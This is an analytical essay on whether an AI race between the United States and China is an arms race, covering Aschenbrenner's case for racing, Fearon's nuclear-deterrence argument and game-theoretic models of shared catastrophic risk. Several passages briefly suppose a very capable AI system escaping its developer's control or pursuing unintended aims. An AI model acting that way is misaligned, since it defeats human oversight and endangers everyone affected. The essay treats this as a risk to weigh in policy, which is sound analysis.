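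The claim about years roughly follows from his own figures. If a century of progress takes ten years, research is running at ten times its usual speed, so a rival that stays two years behind lacks what would usually be 20 years of progress. A three-month lead would equal only two and a half years. For it to equal 20 years, research would have to run at 80 times its usual speed.

Aschenbrenner bases the claim about months partly on speed, but he also suggests that the first superhuman systems might cripple a rival's forces by hacking, before anyone had built new weapons. The claim about months still needs stronger assumptions than the claim about years, and it is the one he uses to argue that no treaty could hold.

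Other forecasts of acceleration are on a similar scale. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely unless countries agree to slow down. It also cites a 2023 survey of AI experts, more than half of whom thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production.

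Dominance could also come more slowly, through economic growth. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, denies that there is an AI arms race but expects countries that adopt AI early to gain power, as the first industrial countries did. In 1790 China had roughly a third of world manufacturing and Europe about a quarter. By 1900 Europe had 62 percent and China 6 percent, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. But this shift took more than a century, and China is now the world's largest manufacturer. The example supports the claim that a technological lead can bring dominance, but not that the loser can never recover.

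Rendall and colleagues are less certain than Aschenbrenner about what superintelligence could do. They think it might give a state a decisive advantage, and that this possibility alone could set off an intense arms race.

For governments, the fifth step was still a prediction when Aschenbrenner wrote. He discussed what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party took AGI seriously. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction unless they have concrete evidence of it. A government that doesn't believe superintelligence is possible has no reason to race for it, though visible progress in AI could change its mind.

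### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Extra warheads eventually added little for a state that could already retaliate. Nobody has identified a similar point of diminishing returns for AI, because better AI might produce better weapons, a larger economy and still better AI. But one may still exist. For example, a rival's nuclear weapons might limit what any lead in AI could achieve. Diminishing returns weaken the incentive to build but don't remove it, as the long Soviet build-up showed.

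AI also differs from nuclear weapons in how far ahead a state could get through a breakout, or rapid build-up. In Fearon's model, states could stop building once another round would not give either of them a winning lead. Aschenbrenner uses similar reasoning to explain why arms control worked in the 1980s. Each superpower still had thousands of warheads, so neither could overwhelm the other with a crash programme. By contrast, a state that secretly speeds up its AI research tenfold does five years' worth of work in six months.

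The large arsenals gave each side a cushion because old warheads kept their value. An older AI system may be worth little against a much better one, so AI competition looks more like Huntington's race in quality. But Huntington thought such races kept rivals close together, while Aschenbrenner's argument requires the leader to get so far ahead, so quickly, that the rival's later discovery no longer helps.

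Aschenbrenner's case for racing also requires the leader to keep its methods secret. He believed that the key ideas behind a new system could be conveyed in an hour-long call, and that poor security at American laboratories would let China steal them. If so, a follower could offset an expensive advance cheaply, and the leader would have less reason to pay for it. He expected these ideas to spread quickly without a large change in policy, and he concluded that the United States had to lock down its laboratories.

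Rivals can also count missiles more easily than they can measure AI capabilities. Rendall and colleagues note that tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead. Schelling worried about uncertainty over the number of missiles, but with AI, governments are also uncertain how much a given system would be worth in a war.

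### Whether to yield to the pressure

Aschenbrenner concludes that the United States and its allies must stay ahead, preferably by about two years. He expects that if their lead were only two months, fear of China would stop them from slowing down for any reason. With a two-year lead, they could use part of that time for safety, perhaps by delaying for six months at a critical moment. Once America was clearly going to win, it could offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in China's affairs, in return for China accepting limits on dangerous uses.

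The early nuclear age offers some evidence against that last step. The Baruch Plan, proposed in 1946 when only the United States had the bomb, would have put atomic energy under international control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports the view that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. Aschenbrenner could answer that a country that had already lost an AI race would be unable to refuse. The Soviet Union could refuse in 1946 because it still expected to build its own bomb.

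Rendall and colleagues accept that states will feel pressure to race but argue that the United States should resist it, because it might lose the race or frighten its rival into war, and either side might lose control of what it built. They think Aschenbrenner takes too much for granted. His plan would work only if China let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and if Washington could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses and cared enough about safety to use its lead for that purpose. They add that an American monopoly could help someone become a dictator in the United States.

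The disagreement depends on how likely a rival is to race even if a government holds back. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the government values the outcome at 0 if neither side races, 20 if only it races, −50 if both do, and −100 if only its rival does. Suppose also that if it races, there is a 90 percent chance that its rival will too. Racing is then worth 0.9 × (−50) + 0.1 × 20 = −43. If the government holds back and the rival races anyway with probability *r*, the expected value is −100*r*. Racing is the better choice only if *r* is above 43 percent.

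Aschenbrenner would put *r* high, since he advises planning for an all-out Chinese effort. Rendall and colleagues would put it lower, because they see no clear sign that China is racing and fear that an American race would provoke it. They would also rate a race between the two countries as worse than −50, which raises the threshold. The threshold would also rise if a country that fell behind could partly recover. If losing was worth −60, for example, racing would make sense only if *r* was above 72 percent. Recovery would be easier if the government could see its rival start and still had time to respond.

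Sarah Kreps offers a different argument for speed. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which neither side knows what the other can do, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed makes companies and countries cut corners. Kreps's argument also depends on the racers being open, but a race for decisive advantage gives each of them a reason to hide its progress.

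### American officials on winning

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first key recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners approved. The Commission defined AGI as systems that match or exceed human abilities in every cognitive domain and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to what other writers call superintelligence. It recommended that Congress fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the Defense Department give AI supplies a "DX" rating so that suppliers would fill the project's orders first.

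The Commission only gives advice, so its recommendation was not government policy, but it was in line with political opinion in Washington. Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), an interview with two of the commissioners, described a broad desire in both parties to outcompete China.

President Trump's administration has also made winning an official goal. It called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and in March 2026 it asked Congress to stop state laws from interfering with a "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance". Two months later, according to Ferguson (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Trump postponed an order setting up a voluntary review of advanced AI models. He told reporters, "We're leading China," and said he did not want to get in the way of that. Press reports attributed the delay to opposition from his former AI adviser, David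 Sacks, so rivalry with China may not have been the real reason. Trump signed a weaker version of the order on 2 June, and in September he was still insisting that whoever wins AI wins.

A government that wants more missiles has to pay for them, but it can speed up AI partly by leaving companies alone. Military budgets therefore don't reflect all the ways a state can respond to a rival.

None of these statements shows that American leaders believe a short lead would be decisive. "Dominance" could mean that American companies sell the most AI. The government has also repeatedly relaxed its controls on advanced chips, for example by letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Leaders who thought that a few months could decide the balance of power would have a strong reason not to let their rival buy the hardware. Rendall and colleagues take the relaxed controls as a sign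 that Washington has not consistently been racing. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of how the 2024 forecasts turned out, Dubach likewise finds that commercial deals and looser controls do not fit the security response that Aschenbrenner expected.

### Would a state build less if its rival did?

The main objection to calling this an arms race is that much of the investment would happen without any rival state. Scharre uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, in which two or more countries increase military spending unusually fast because of their rivalry and not for domestic reasons. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5 percent a year normal and counted more than 10 percent as racing. By one estimate, the US Defense Department spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, or 0.7 percent of its budget. Private investment was much larger, but most of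 it was not in weapons. These figures are old, but the objection does not depend on them. Hatz finds that scholars generally avoid the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI has so many uses besides weapons.

A useful test of whether states are racing is whether one would build less if its rival did. In 2026 Ferguson listed several limits on AI's growth, including the ability of capital markets to finance up to $9 trillion of AI investment over five years, or up to $1.8 trillion a year on average. He distinguishes a race between two superpowers from a race between a handful of companies, and most of this money belongs to the race between companies. If China stopped building data centres, American companies would still compete with each other for customers, so most of their spending would probably fail the test.

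Some American investment in AI might be a response to China. A political fund backed by one of OpenAI's founders and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argues that AI rules would let China gain superiority. The White House has asked Congress to speed up permits for data centres. If fear of China helps companies get lighter rules and faster permits, they can build more than they otherwise would. Nobody seems to have measured this effect. If, for example, American companies would invest $900 billion a year without the rivalry and $1 trillion with it, only a tenth of the total would be a response to China, but Chinese planners would see the full $1 trillion.

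State programmes more clearly depend on what rivals do. The Commission wanted its proposed project to reach AGI first, a goal that makes little sense without a rival. Military automation can also be a direct response to an enemy's actions. Robert Work, then the deputy US defence secretary, asked what America should do if its competitors let machines make faster combat decisions, "even if they're bad". Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang claim in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) that arms race dynamics are already visible as countries test military AI in smaller wars. This is a qualitative judgement and does not show how much one country's programme depends on another's.

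A state may pass the test without being afraid. A government that wants the prestige of being first might also relax if its rival gave up, as Hatz notes in discussing research on the Space Race. The desire for prestige falls outside Acton's definition of arms race instability but within the wider one.

Even investment made purely for profit can create such an incentive, because Jervis's security dilemma does not require anyone to mean harm. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military uses of AI are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. A foreign government cannot be sure whether a new American data centre will serve office workers or weapons designers, and the centre could later serve either. That government may then start its own programme, and the United States may respond. Both governments' responses would pass the test, though the companies' original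 investment would not.

The profit motive may also make such a build-up harder to stop. Two governments that are building missiles only because of each other can agree to build fewer. But if companies would have built their data centres even without the rivalry, a government that offers to limit them has to give up income as well as weapons, and persuade the companies to accept the limits.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

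Chinese leaders do not appear to be racing to superintelligence, at least in public. Rendall and colleagues do not see the secrecy or technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if governments believe this story.

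China is competing in AI. In its 2024 report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission described large Chinese subsidies for AI, chips, robotics and batteries, intended to make the country self-sufficient and dominant in important industries. The commission is hardly neutral, but even it describes an industrial policy in which AI is one of several technologies. A country can want to lead the world in selling AI without believing that building superintelligence first would decide the whole competition between states.

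The public evidence is limited, because a government that had decided to race in secret would also say little about it. By late 2025, American journalists were also reporting that people in China had begun to talk about superintelligence. Stronger evidence of racing would be Beijing taking advanced research out of public view, or moving scarce chips from profitable services to a state project soon after an American advance. Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could push China into one.

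## The case that an AI lead would not overturn nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons may allow countries to resist a rival with a large lead in AI, contrary to what the case for racing assumes. James Fearon, whose model of build-ups predicts when two states will stop arming, makes this argument in his chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues. He says a country with AGI still could not invade a well-prepared nuclear power, or coerce it over anything it cared about deeply. If so, reaching AGI first would be worth far less than Aschenbrenner supposes, and governments would have less reason to race. Fearon uses "AGI" loosely, for everything from current systems to superintelligence, because other writers have predicted a military revolution from each of them.

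### Fearon's argument

A state once had to defeat its enemy's army before it could do much harm to the enemy's cities. Nuclear weapons removed that requirement, so a weak country can now protect itself from a far stronger one. North Korea has a tiny economy, less than half as many people as South Korea, and 7 percent as many as the United States. Fearon still thinks its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they have not noticeably helped it make North Korea stop developing its own.

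He compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the outcome. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a poorer country that cares more can outbid a richer one.

A country with AGI could escape this only with a disarming strike, which destroys a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can use them, or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment, and thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned. Nobody could rehearse it realistically, or improve it by watching it run as engineers do with an air traffic system, because it would happen once, against an enemy trying to deceive the attacker. AGI might produce better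 simulations, but its owners would struggle to tell whether the forecasts had become more accurate or only more misleading.

The rival would also respond, and Fearon thinks it would have many options even without AGI. It could add decoys, or keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, depending on the country, where enemy submarine hunters cannot follow. If missile defences improved, it could use missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle small bombs into the enemy's cities in advance. Worries about American missile defence already appear to have contributed to Russia's work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel long distances by itself.

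Edward Geist reached a similar conclusion in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. According to Fearon, Geist argues that computers may never be able to combine readings from many sensors into a reliable picture of where every weapon is. The attacker has too little information and too many possibilities to work through, even with a quantum computer, and the defender can add decoys to make the problem harder. When a problem is too hard to solve exactly, a good approximate answer is usually still possible. That would be enough for most military purposes, but an attacker who finds most of a rival's missiles will still face retaliation from the rest.

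Fearon admits he has no answer to some imagined powers. If AGI could control the minds of a country's leaders, for example, nuclear deterrence might well fail. But he doubts that racing for such powers would make sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with them.

### Destroying every launcher

A disarming strike would have to be nearly perfect. Suppose a state has 100 launchers, and an attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 100 is the chance of destroying one, raised to the 100th power.

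| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 100 | Average number that survive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | about 1 in 38,000 | 10 |
| 99% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 0.01 |

Raising the chance of destroying each launcher from 99 to 99.9 percent would turn an attack that will probably fail into one that will probably work, but the attacker could not easily find out which chance it had. To be 95 percent confident of missing fewer than one launcher in a thousand, the attacker would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure. It might test a sensor or a missile that many times, but it could never test the whole attack.

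*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race to AGI, includes a formula for a nuclear standoff. The attacker breaks even when the prize is worth [I + (1 − π)D]/π, where π is the chance that a strike disarms the rival, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of attacking. If I is zero, the prize must be worth 1.7 times the damage when π is 37 percent, but only about a tenth of it when π is 90 percent. A ruthless leader who believed the chance was 90 percent might be tempted to strike.

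The same model assumes that whoever reaches AGI first will dominate in every domain and face no threat of retaliation. Fearon disputes this assumption. If he is right, the formula for a nuclear standoff still applies after one side has AGI.

The table may also overstate the defender's chance of keeping any launchers, because one method might find them all. Suppose a new detection method has a 99 percent chance of working, and finds all 100 launchers if it does. The attacker's chance against any one launcher is still 99 percent, but its chance against all of them rises from 37 percent to 99 percent. If the method fails, however, all 100 survive, whereas independent failures would usually leave only one or two.

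A state can protect itself by keeping several kinds of launcher that an attacker must find in different ways. If the attacker needed three separate methods, each with an 80 percent chance of working, the chance that all three would work would be only 51 percent. Britain lacks this protection because it keeps its nuclear weapons only on submarines.

### Could AI find submarines and mobile missiles?

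*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the main opposing case. Pimpale thinks disarming strikes have been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that AI could make the necessary equipment much cheaper by the mid-2030s. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine. He expects satellites that measure depth with pulses of light to find stationary submarines within 200 metres of the surface, though only in clear weather. Both kinds of satellite would give brief sightings, so underwater drones would have to track the submarines afterwards.

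Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, speaking with Nikita Lalwani on the 80,000 Hours podcast, agrees that AI might pick out faint signals from submarines by combining sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite data. But he expects submarines to remain very hard to find. An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and the oceans are getting noisier while submarines get quieter. A defender can also jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers. Winter-Levy cites Tom Stefanick, another researcher, who judges that missile submarines are likely to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond.

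Finding submarines would take better hardware as well as more sensors. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that underwater drones have little power and cannot easily communicate. He thinks that even at the narrow passages British and Chinese submarines must use, an attacker would need so many sensors that it would have to wait for better batteries and electronics.

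From the 1960s to the 1980s, according to Winter-Levy, the United States was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom to reach the open Atlantic. But the Soviet Union also had missiles on land, so finding its submarines was not enough to disarm it. A new tracking method could make submarines vulnerable again, but one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed only one could still lose its cities.

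Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which are probably easier to find than submarines. Pimpale thinks his radar satellites could track them, and Horowitz describes how drones could do the same. However, the attacker must also send each location to a weapon that can arrive before the truck moves away. If a truck drives at 40 kilometres an hour and a missile takes 30 minutes, the truck could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it was found, an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. Pimpale notes that a missile fired on a low path from a submarine could travel 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes. This would shrink the area to about 140 square kilometres, and roads would narrow it further. Faster missiles may therefore matter as much as better AI for attacking trucks.

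### Attacks on command systems

A state might prevent retaliation by stopping the order to fire, without finding any launchers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that autonomous weapons could knock out command systems especially quickly, and Rendall and colleagues worry about AI-assisted hacking. A capability that stayed hidden until the attack would be particularly dangerous, because the victim would have no reason to prepare.

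Fearon replies that states already keep much of their nuclear equipment off outside networks and could isolate it more thoroughly. They could protect the remaining radio links with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. Even a successful attack would probably disrupt communications only temporarily, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Pimpale himself doubts that anyone could hack early-warning systems outright, though he thinks AI could find flaws that would let an attacker confuse or delay them.

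The United States may be making AI part of its "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop enemy missiles before they take off. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* bases this conclusion on contracts, government documents and officials' statements. A rival has reason to respond to these plans even if they would not work. A government that fears losing its communications might buy more launchers, or let local commanders fire without orders from the capital.

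### Missile defence and its cost

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that an attacker could also rely on missile defences to stop whatever its first strike missed. Suppose the attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each of 100 single-warhead launchers, and a 90 percent chance of intercepting each warhead that remains. On average, only one warhead will get through, the same result as a strike with a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher and no missile defence. But if a submarine survives and fires 200 warheads, a defence that stops 90 percent of them will still let 20 through.

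Pimpale's argument depends on how much such a defence would cost. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. He then supposes that AI cuts the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the price of the missile stays the same. At those prices, a country could put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, and its rival could not afford to keep up.

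Pimpale's figures do not fully support this. The price in his example falls a hundredfold, but he forecasts only a tenfold reduction in the cost of military hardware. At that price, an interceptor would cost as much as the missile, even if no interceptor missed and the attacker used no decoys. He also cites the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and administration make up about half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require cutting production and launch costs by 70 to 80 percent. He expects some savings there, because most of the cost of many components comes from design and testing.

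The rival could also avoid the interceptors with torpedoes or smuggled bombs. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* mentions more desperate threats, such as exploding a huge radioactive bomb on its own territory or releasing an engineered disease. Threats like these might preserve deterrence, but they would make any failure of it far worse.

### Would the defender have enough time?

Countermeasures help only if a state can put them in place before its rival acts. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. At the pace Aschenbrenner imagines, a rival could do more than a century of research in that time. Lalwani accepts that a very sudden acceleration could change the assessment she shares with Winter-Levy.

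The attacker would have to build things too, and its rival could watch thousands of satellites or interceptors going into orbit. The rival would then have time for quicker measures such as dispersing trucks, making decoys and sending more submarines to sea. A new way of processing data from existing sensors would give much less warning. Fearon's argument is therefore weaker against a secret advance in software than against a lead that needs a large military build-up. It also depends on states having prepared before the advance comes.

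### Insecure states and risky uses of AI

Horowitz argues that a nuclear-armed state with more confidence in its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate, is less likely to use AI in dangerous ways. Automated systems can react faster or stay at sea for longer, but they may also be less reliable. A state that can already retaliate has little need to take that risk, though one that fears losing its leaders in the first minutes of a war might take it.

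He thinks this helps explain why American officials have shown little enthusiasm for putting AI into core nuclear systems, while Russia, which sees its conventional forces as weaker, has shown interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might also be tempted by such systems. Dictators may also want them because machines would reduce their dependence on soldiers they do not trust.

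Horowitz thinks the danger is greatest when people first adopt a technology and overestimate how well it works. An AI system for detecting nuclear attacks would have to learn from simulated data, because there is no large set of data from real attacks. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely detected incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, but an officer who trusted AI too much might have believed the warning.

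Horowitz acknowledges the lack of evidence, since militaries have barely begun to use AI in this area, and he does not claim that insecure states will always take these risks. But he notes that a larger arsenal might reduce a state's need for dangerous uses of AI. His argument suggests that an agreement to limit launchers could push an insecure state towards automation, while an agreement against automation could push it to build more launchers.

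### What governments believe, and what they would build

Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a government might start a build-up even if Fearon is right about what AI can do. Mueller writes mainly about attacks meant to stop a rival's AI development, but beliefs affect decisions to build weapons in the same way.

Doubts about AI could keep a crisis stable while an arms race continued. Leaders have to be almost certain that a disarming strike will work before they launch one, and Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe an AI system that claimed to know the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. A defender needs far less certainty to start building more weapons. If Chinese leaders thought there was even a one-in-ten chance that American AI would make their missiles useless, they would have good reason to strengthen their forces years in advance.

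The frightened government might try to match its rival's AI, but it could also buy more nuclear weapons. Fearon concedes that if AI weakens existing forces, states may race to restore their ability to retaliate, which could be dangerous as well as expensive. Suppose an attacker's chance of destroying each of the 100 launchers rises from 99 to 99.9 percent. The defender would need about 1,000 launchers to bring the attacker's chance of destroying them all back down to 37 percent only by adding launchers, though better hiding places would probably be cheaper.

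Such a build-up would be arms race instability even in Acton's narrow sense, since it would come from fear of a nuclear first strike. Pimpale expects that the prospect of these systems, even before they are built, would encourage states to expand their arsenals and rely more on launching at the first warning of an attack. The stronger country might then respond to the growing arsenals by building more interceptors.

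If Fearon is right, a government that has fallen behind in AI can protect itself without catching up. As long as it can still retaliate, it can let its rival lead for a while, which reduces the pressure to race for AGI. It may have to spend more on submarines to keep that ability, so Fearon's argument does not show that AI will leave nuclear competition stable.

### What a lead would still be worth

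Only nine countries have nuclear weapons (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*). The deterrence Fearon describes does not directly protect the others unless a nuclear ally is willing to run risks for them. He thinks that even between nuclear powers, better targeting could help a state seize territory its opponent does not consider vital. He gives the dangerous example of Taiwan, where China might use AI to disable American forces early in an attack. He guesses that AI will eventually favour defenders, because attackers have to move and expose themselves, but the first country to use it well could have a temporary advantage.

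Cyber superiority could matter in the same way. If one side could break into the other's military networks while keeping its own secure, its conventional forces would become much more effective, at least for a time. If both sides could break into each other's networks, neither could be sure its equipment would work, which might make both more reluctant to attack.

Economic growth would be valuable whether or not it brought military power, and it would also pay for more weapons and give the leader more influence over trade and technology. But wealth has limited power to coerce. Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage over Russia on issues for which Russia would risk nuclear war.

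These advantages give states reasons to compete, but a country that misses them can usually try again later. In the earlier example of a government deciding whether to race, racing had an expected value of −43. If nuclear weapons reduced the loss from falling behind from 100 to less than 43, and nothing else changed, the government would do better to hold back even if it knew its rival would race. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might similarly let the Americans reach AGI first, learn what they could through espionage, and try to make better use of the technology.

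## Does a danger shared by all racers restrain them?

A government that could safely fall behind in AI might still worry about the system it was building. If people lost control of a very capable AI system, the damage could reach both its developer and the developer's rivals. Some writers think this shared danger gives each government a self-interested reason to hold back. Others think it changes nothing, because a government that expects its rival to go ahead will face the danger whatever it does. Both groups rely on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

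### One game at different levels of risk

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, uses a game in which two players, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player that starts gains 1 but causes expected damage of *r* (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability) to itself and its rival. If the risks are additive and both players start, each suffers expected damage of 2*r*. The table gives the payoff to one player.

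| Expected damage (*r*) | Neither starts | Only this player starts | Only its rival starts | Both start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 1/2 |
| 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | −3/4 | −1/2 |
| 3/2 | 0 | −1/2 | −3/2 | −2 |

When *r* is 1/4, each player does better by starting, whatever its rival does, and both end up better off than if neither had started.

When *r* is 3/4, the players face a prisoner's dilemma. Researchers at RAND, an American institute, developed this thought experiment in the 1950s, according to RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). In the usual story, police question two partners in crime separately. Each can shorten his own sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both serve longer than if they had kept silent. Here, a player whose rival waits gets 1/4 by starting and 0 by waiting. If the rival starts,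 the player gets −1/2 by starting and −3/4 by waiting. So both start, and each loses 1/2. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds the same structure in the familiar argument that if we don't build AGI, someone worse will.

When *r* is 3/2, a player does better by holding back in either case, even if it cares nothing about its rival.

Starting always changes a player's own payoff by 1 − *r*, so both players start if *r* is below 1. If *r* is also above 1/2, both end up worse off than if neither had started. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only when *r* is between 1/2 and 1. If the danger keeps growing, *r* eventually exceeds 1 and the race ends.

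### When a second racer adds no danger

That conclusion depends on each player's risk adding to the other's. Suppose instead that recursive self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. A second player then adds no danger by starting, because each player's expected damage is *r* whether one or both of them start.

When *r* is 3/2, a player should hold back if its rival does, since starting would give it −1/2 instead of 0. But if the rival starts, the player suffers the damage either way, so it does better to start too and take the benefit, getting −1/2 instead of −3/2.

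Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both wait for it, while either can catch a hare alone. Each would rather share the stag, but a hunter who expects the other to leave should go after a hare. The game has two equilibria, one in which both players hold back and one in which both start. In either case, neither player gains by switching alone.

Conitzer prefers a different story, about two tenants who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, though neither would light one if he lived there alone. But a tenant who goes without candles still loses everything if his neighbour lights them and the house is flammable. Conitzer thinks people would end up in this situation mainly through habit. Perhaps the tenants used to light tiny candles, and now the shops sell only large ones. AI developers may likewise expect everyone to press ahead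 because everyone always has.

A larger danger (a higher *r*) still encourages restraint, as long as a player is unsure what its rival will do. If the player thinks its rival will start with probability *p*, starting is worth 1 − *r* and holding back is worth −*pr*, so starting is better only if *p* is above 1 − 1/*r*. With *r* at 3/2, the player will start if it puts the chance of its rival starting above one in three. With *r* at 10, it will start only if it puts that chance above 90 percent.

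Conitzer suspects that the truth lies between his two extremes. His game is easy to extend to a middle case in which a second process adds half as much damage as the first:

| Damage added by the second process | Harmless competition | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Both hold back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As much as the first | *r* below 1/2 | 1/2 to 1 | never | above 1 |
| Half as much | *r* below 2/3 | 2/3 to 1 | 1 to 2 | above 2 |
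| None | *r* below 1 | never | above 1 | never |

How far the risks from separate projects add up depends on why AI might go wrong. If two projects each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 19 percent, nearly the sum of the two. If all the projects rely on a method with the same hidden flaw, the chance may stay at 10 percent however many there are. Rivals who copy each other's methods would probably share more flaws.

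### Cutting corners, and choosing before the race

Developers can also go faster by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) is an early model of this. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a game in which competing developers choose how much safety to give up for speed. In this game, the harm from a disaster cannot exceed the value of winning. Competition leads the players to skimp on safety, and they skimp more if they know too much about each other's progress.

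An example suggests why information could do harm. Suppose each point of precaution slows a developer by one point, and one developer is known to be 10 points ahead. Its rival can try to catch up by dropping all precautions, and the leader can then take only 10 points of precaution without falling behind. If neither knew who was ahead, giving up a point of precaution would certainly add to the danger but might barely improve the chance of winning. Schelling, by contrast, expected better information to calm a missile race. He was worried about governments that overestimated their rivals, while in this example the rivals know exactly how close they are.

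*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, reaches a more hopeful result. According to David Tan's summary in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the report models two identical players who choose whether to develop AGI safely or to race. They start in a prisoner's dilemma, but mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium if the expected harm from misaligned AGI (AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend) is greater than the advantage of being first. In Conitzer's game without added risk, the corresponding condition is that *r* exceeds 1.

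The result depends on each player being able to hold back before the other has committed to racing. Another RAND publication, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also finds that cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

### Does the race defeat itself?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the premises of people who want the United States to race. They accept that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. But they argue that these same premises make racing extremely dangerous, because it could lead to war, loss of control and the end of democracy at home. Rendall and colleagues also see these dangers.

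Katzke and Futerman's most relevant argument here is about control. A system that could defeat the world's strongest armies would be a mortal threat to its developer if it escaped control. A lead would also be decisive only if the system improved too quickly for rivals to catch up, which would leave its developer little time to work out how to control it. If a system could become that powerful, this is a good argument that losing control of it would be very harmful. It is less informative about how likely that loss is, and Katzke and Futerman do not estimate the probability.

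They conclude that governments face a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a player thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, the expected payoff is 10*q* from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing, so holding back is better if *q* is above one in nine. With payoffs like these, even checks on an agreement that are far from perfect could be good enough.

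But this low figure depends on a state losing little by being the only one to hold back. On Katzke and Futerman's own premises, that state could end up at its rival's mercy. If that outcome were worth −100 instead of 0, a state would need to be 93 percent confident that its rival would hold back. If a race between the two were also almost as bad, at −90, 56 percent would be enough. So the argument depends on how much worse it is to hold back alone than to race.

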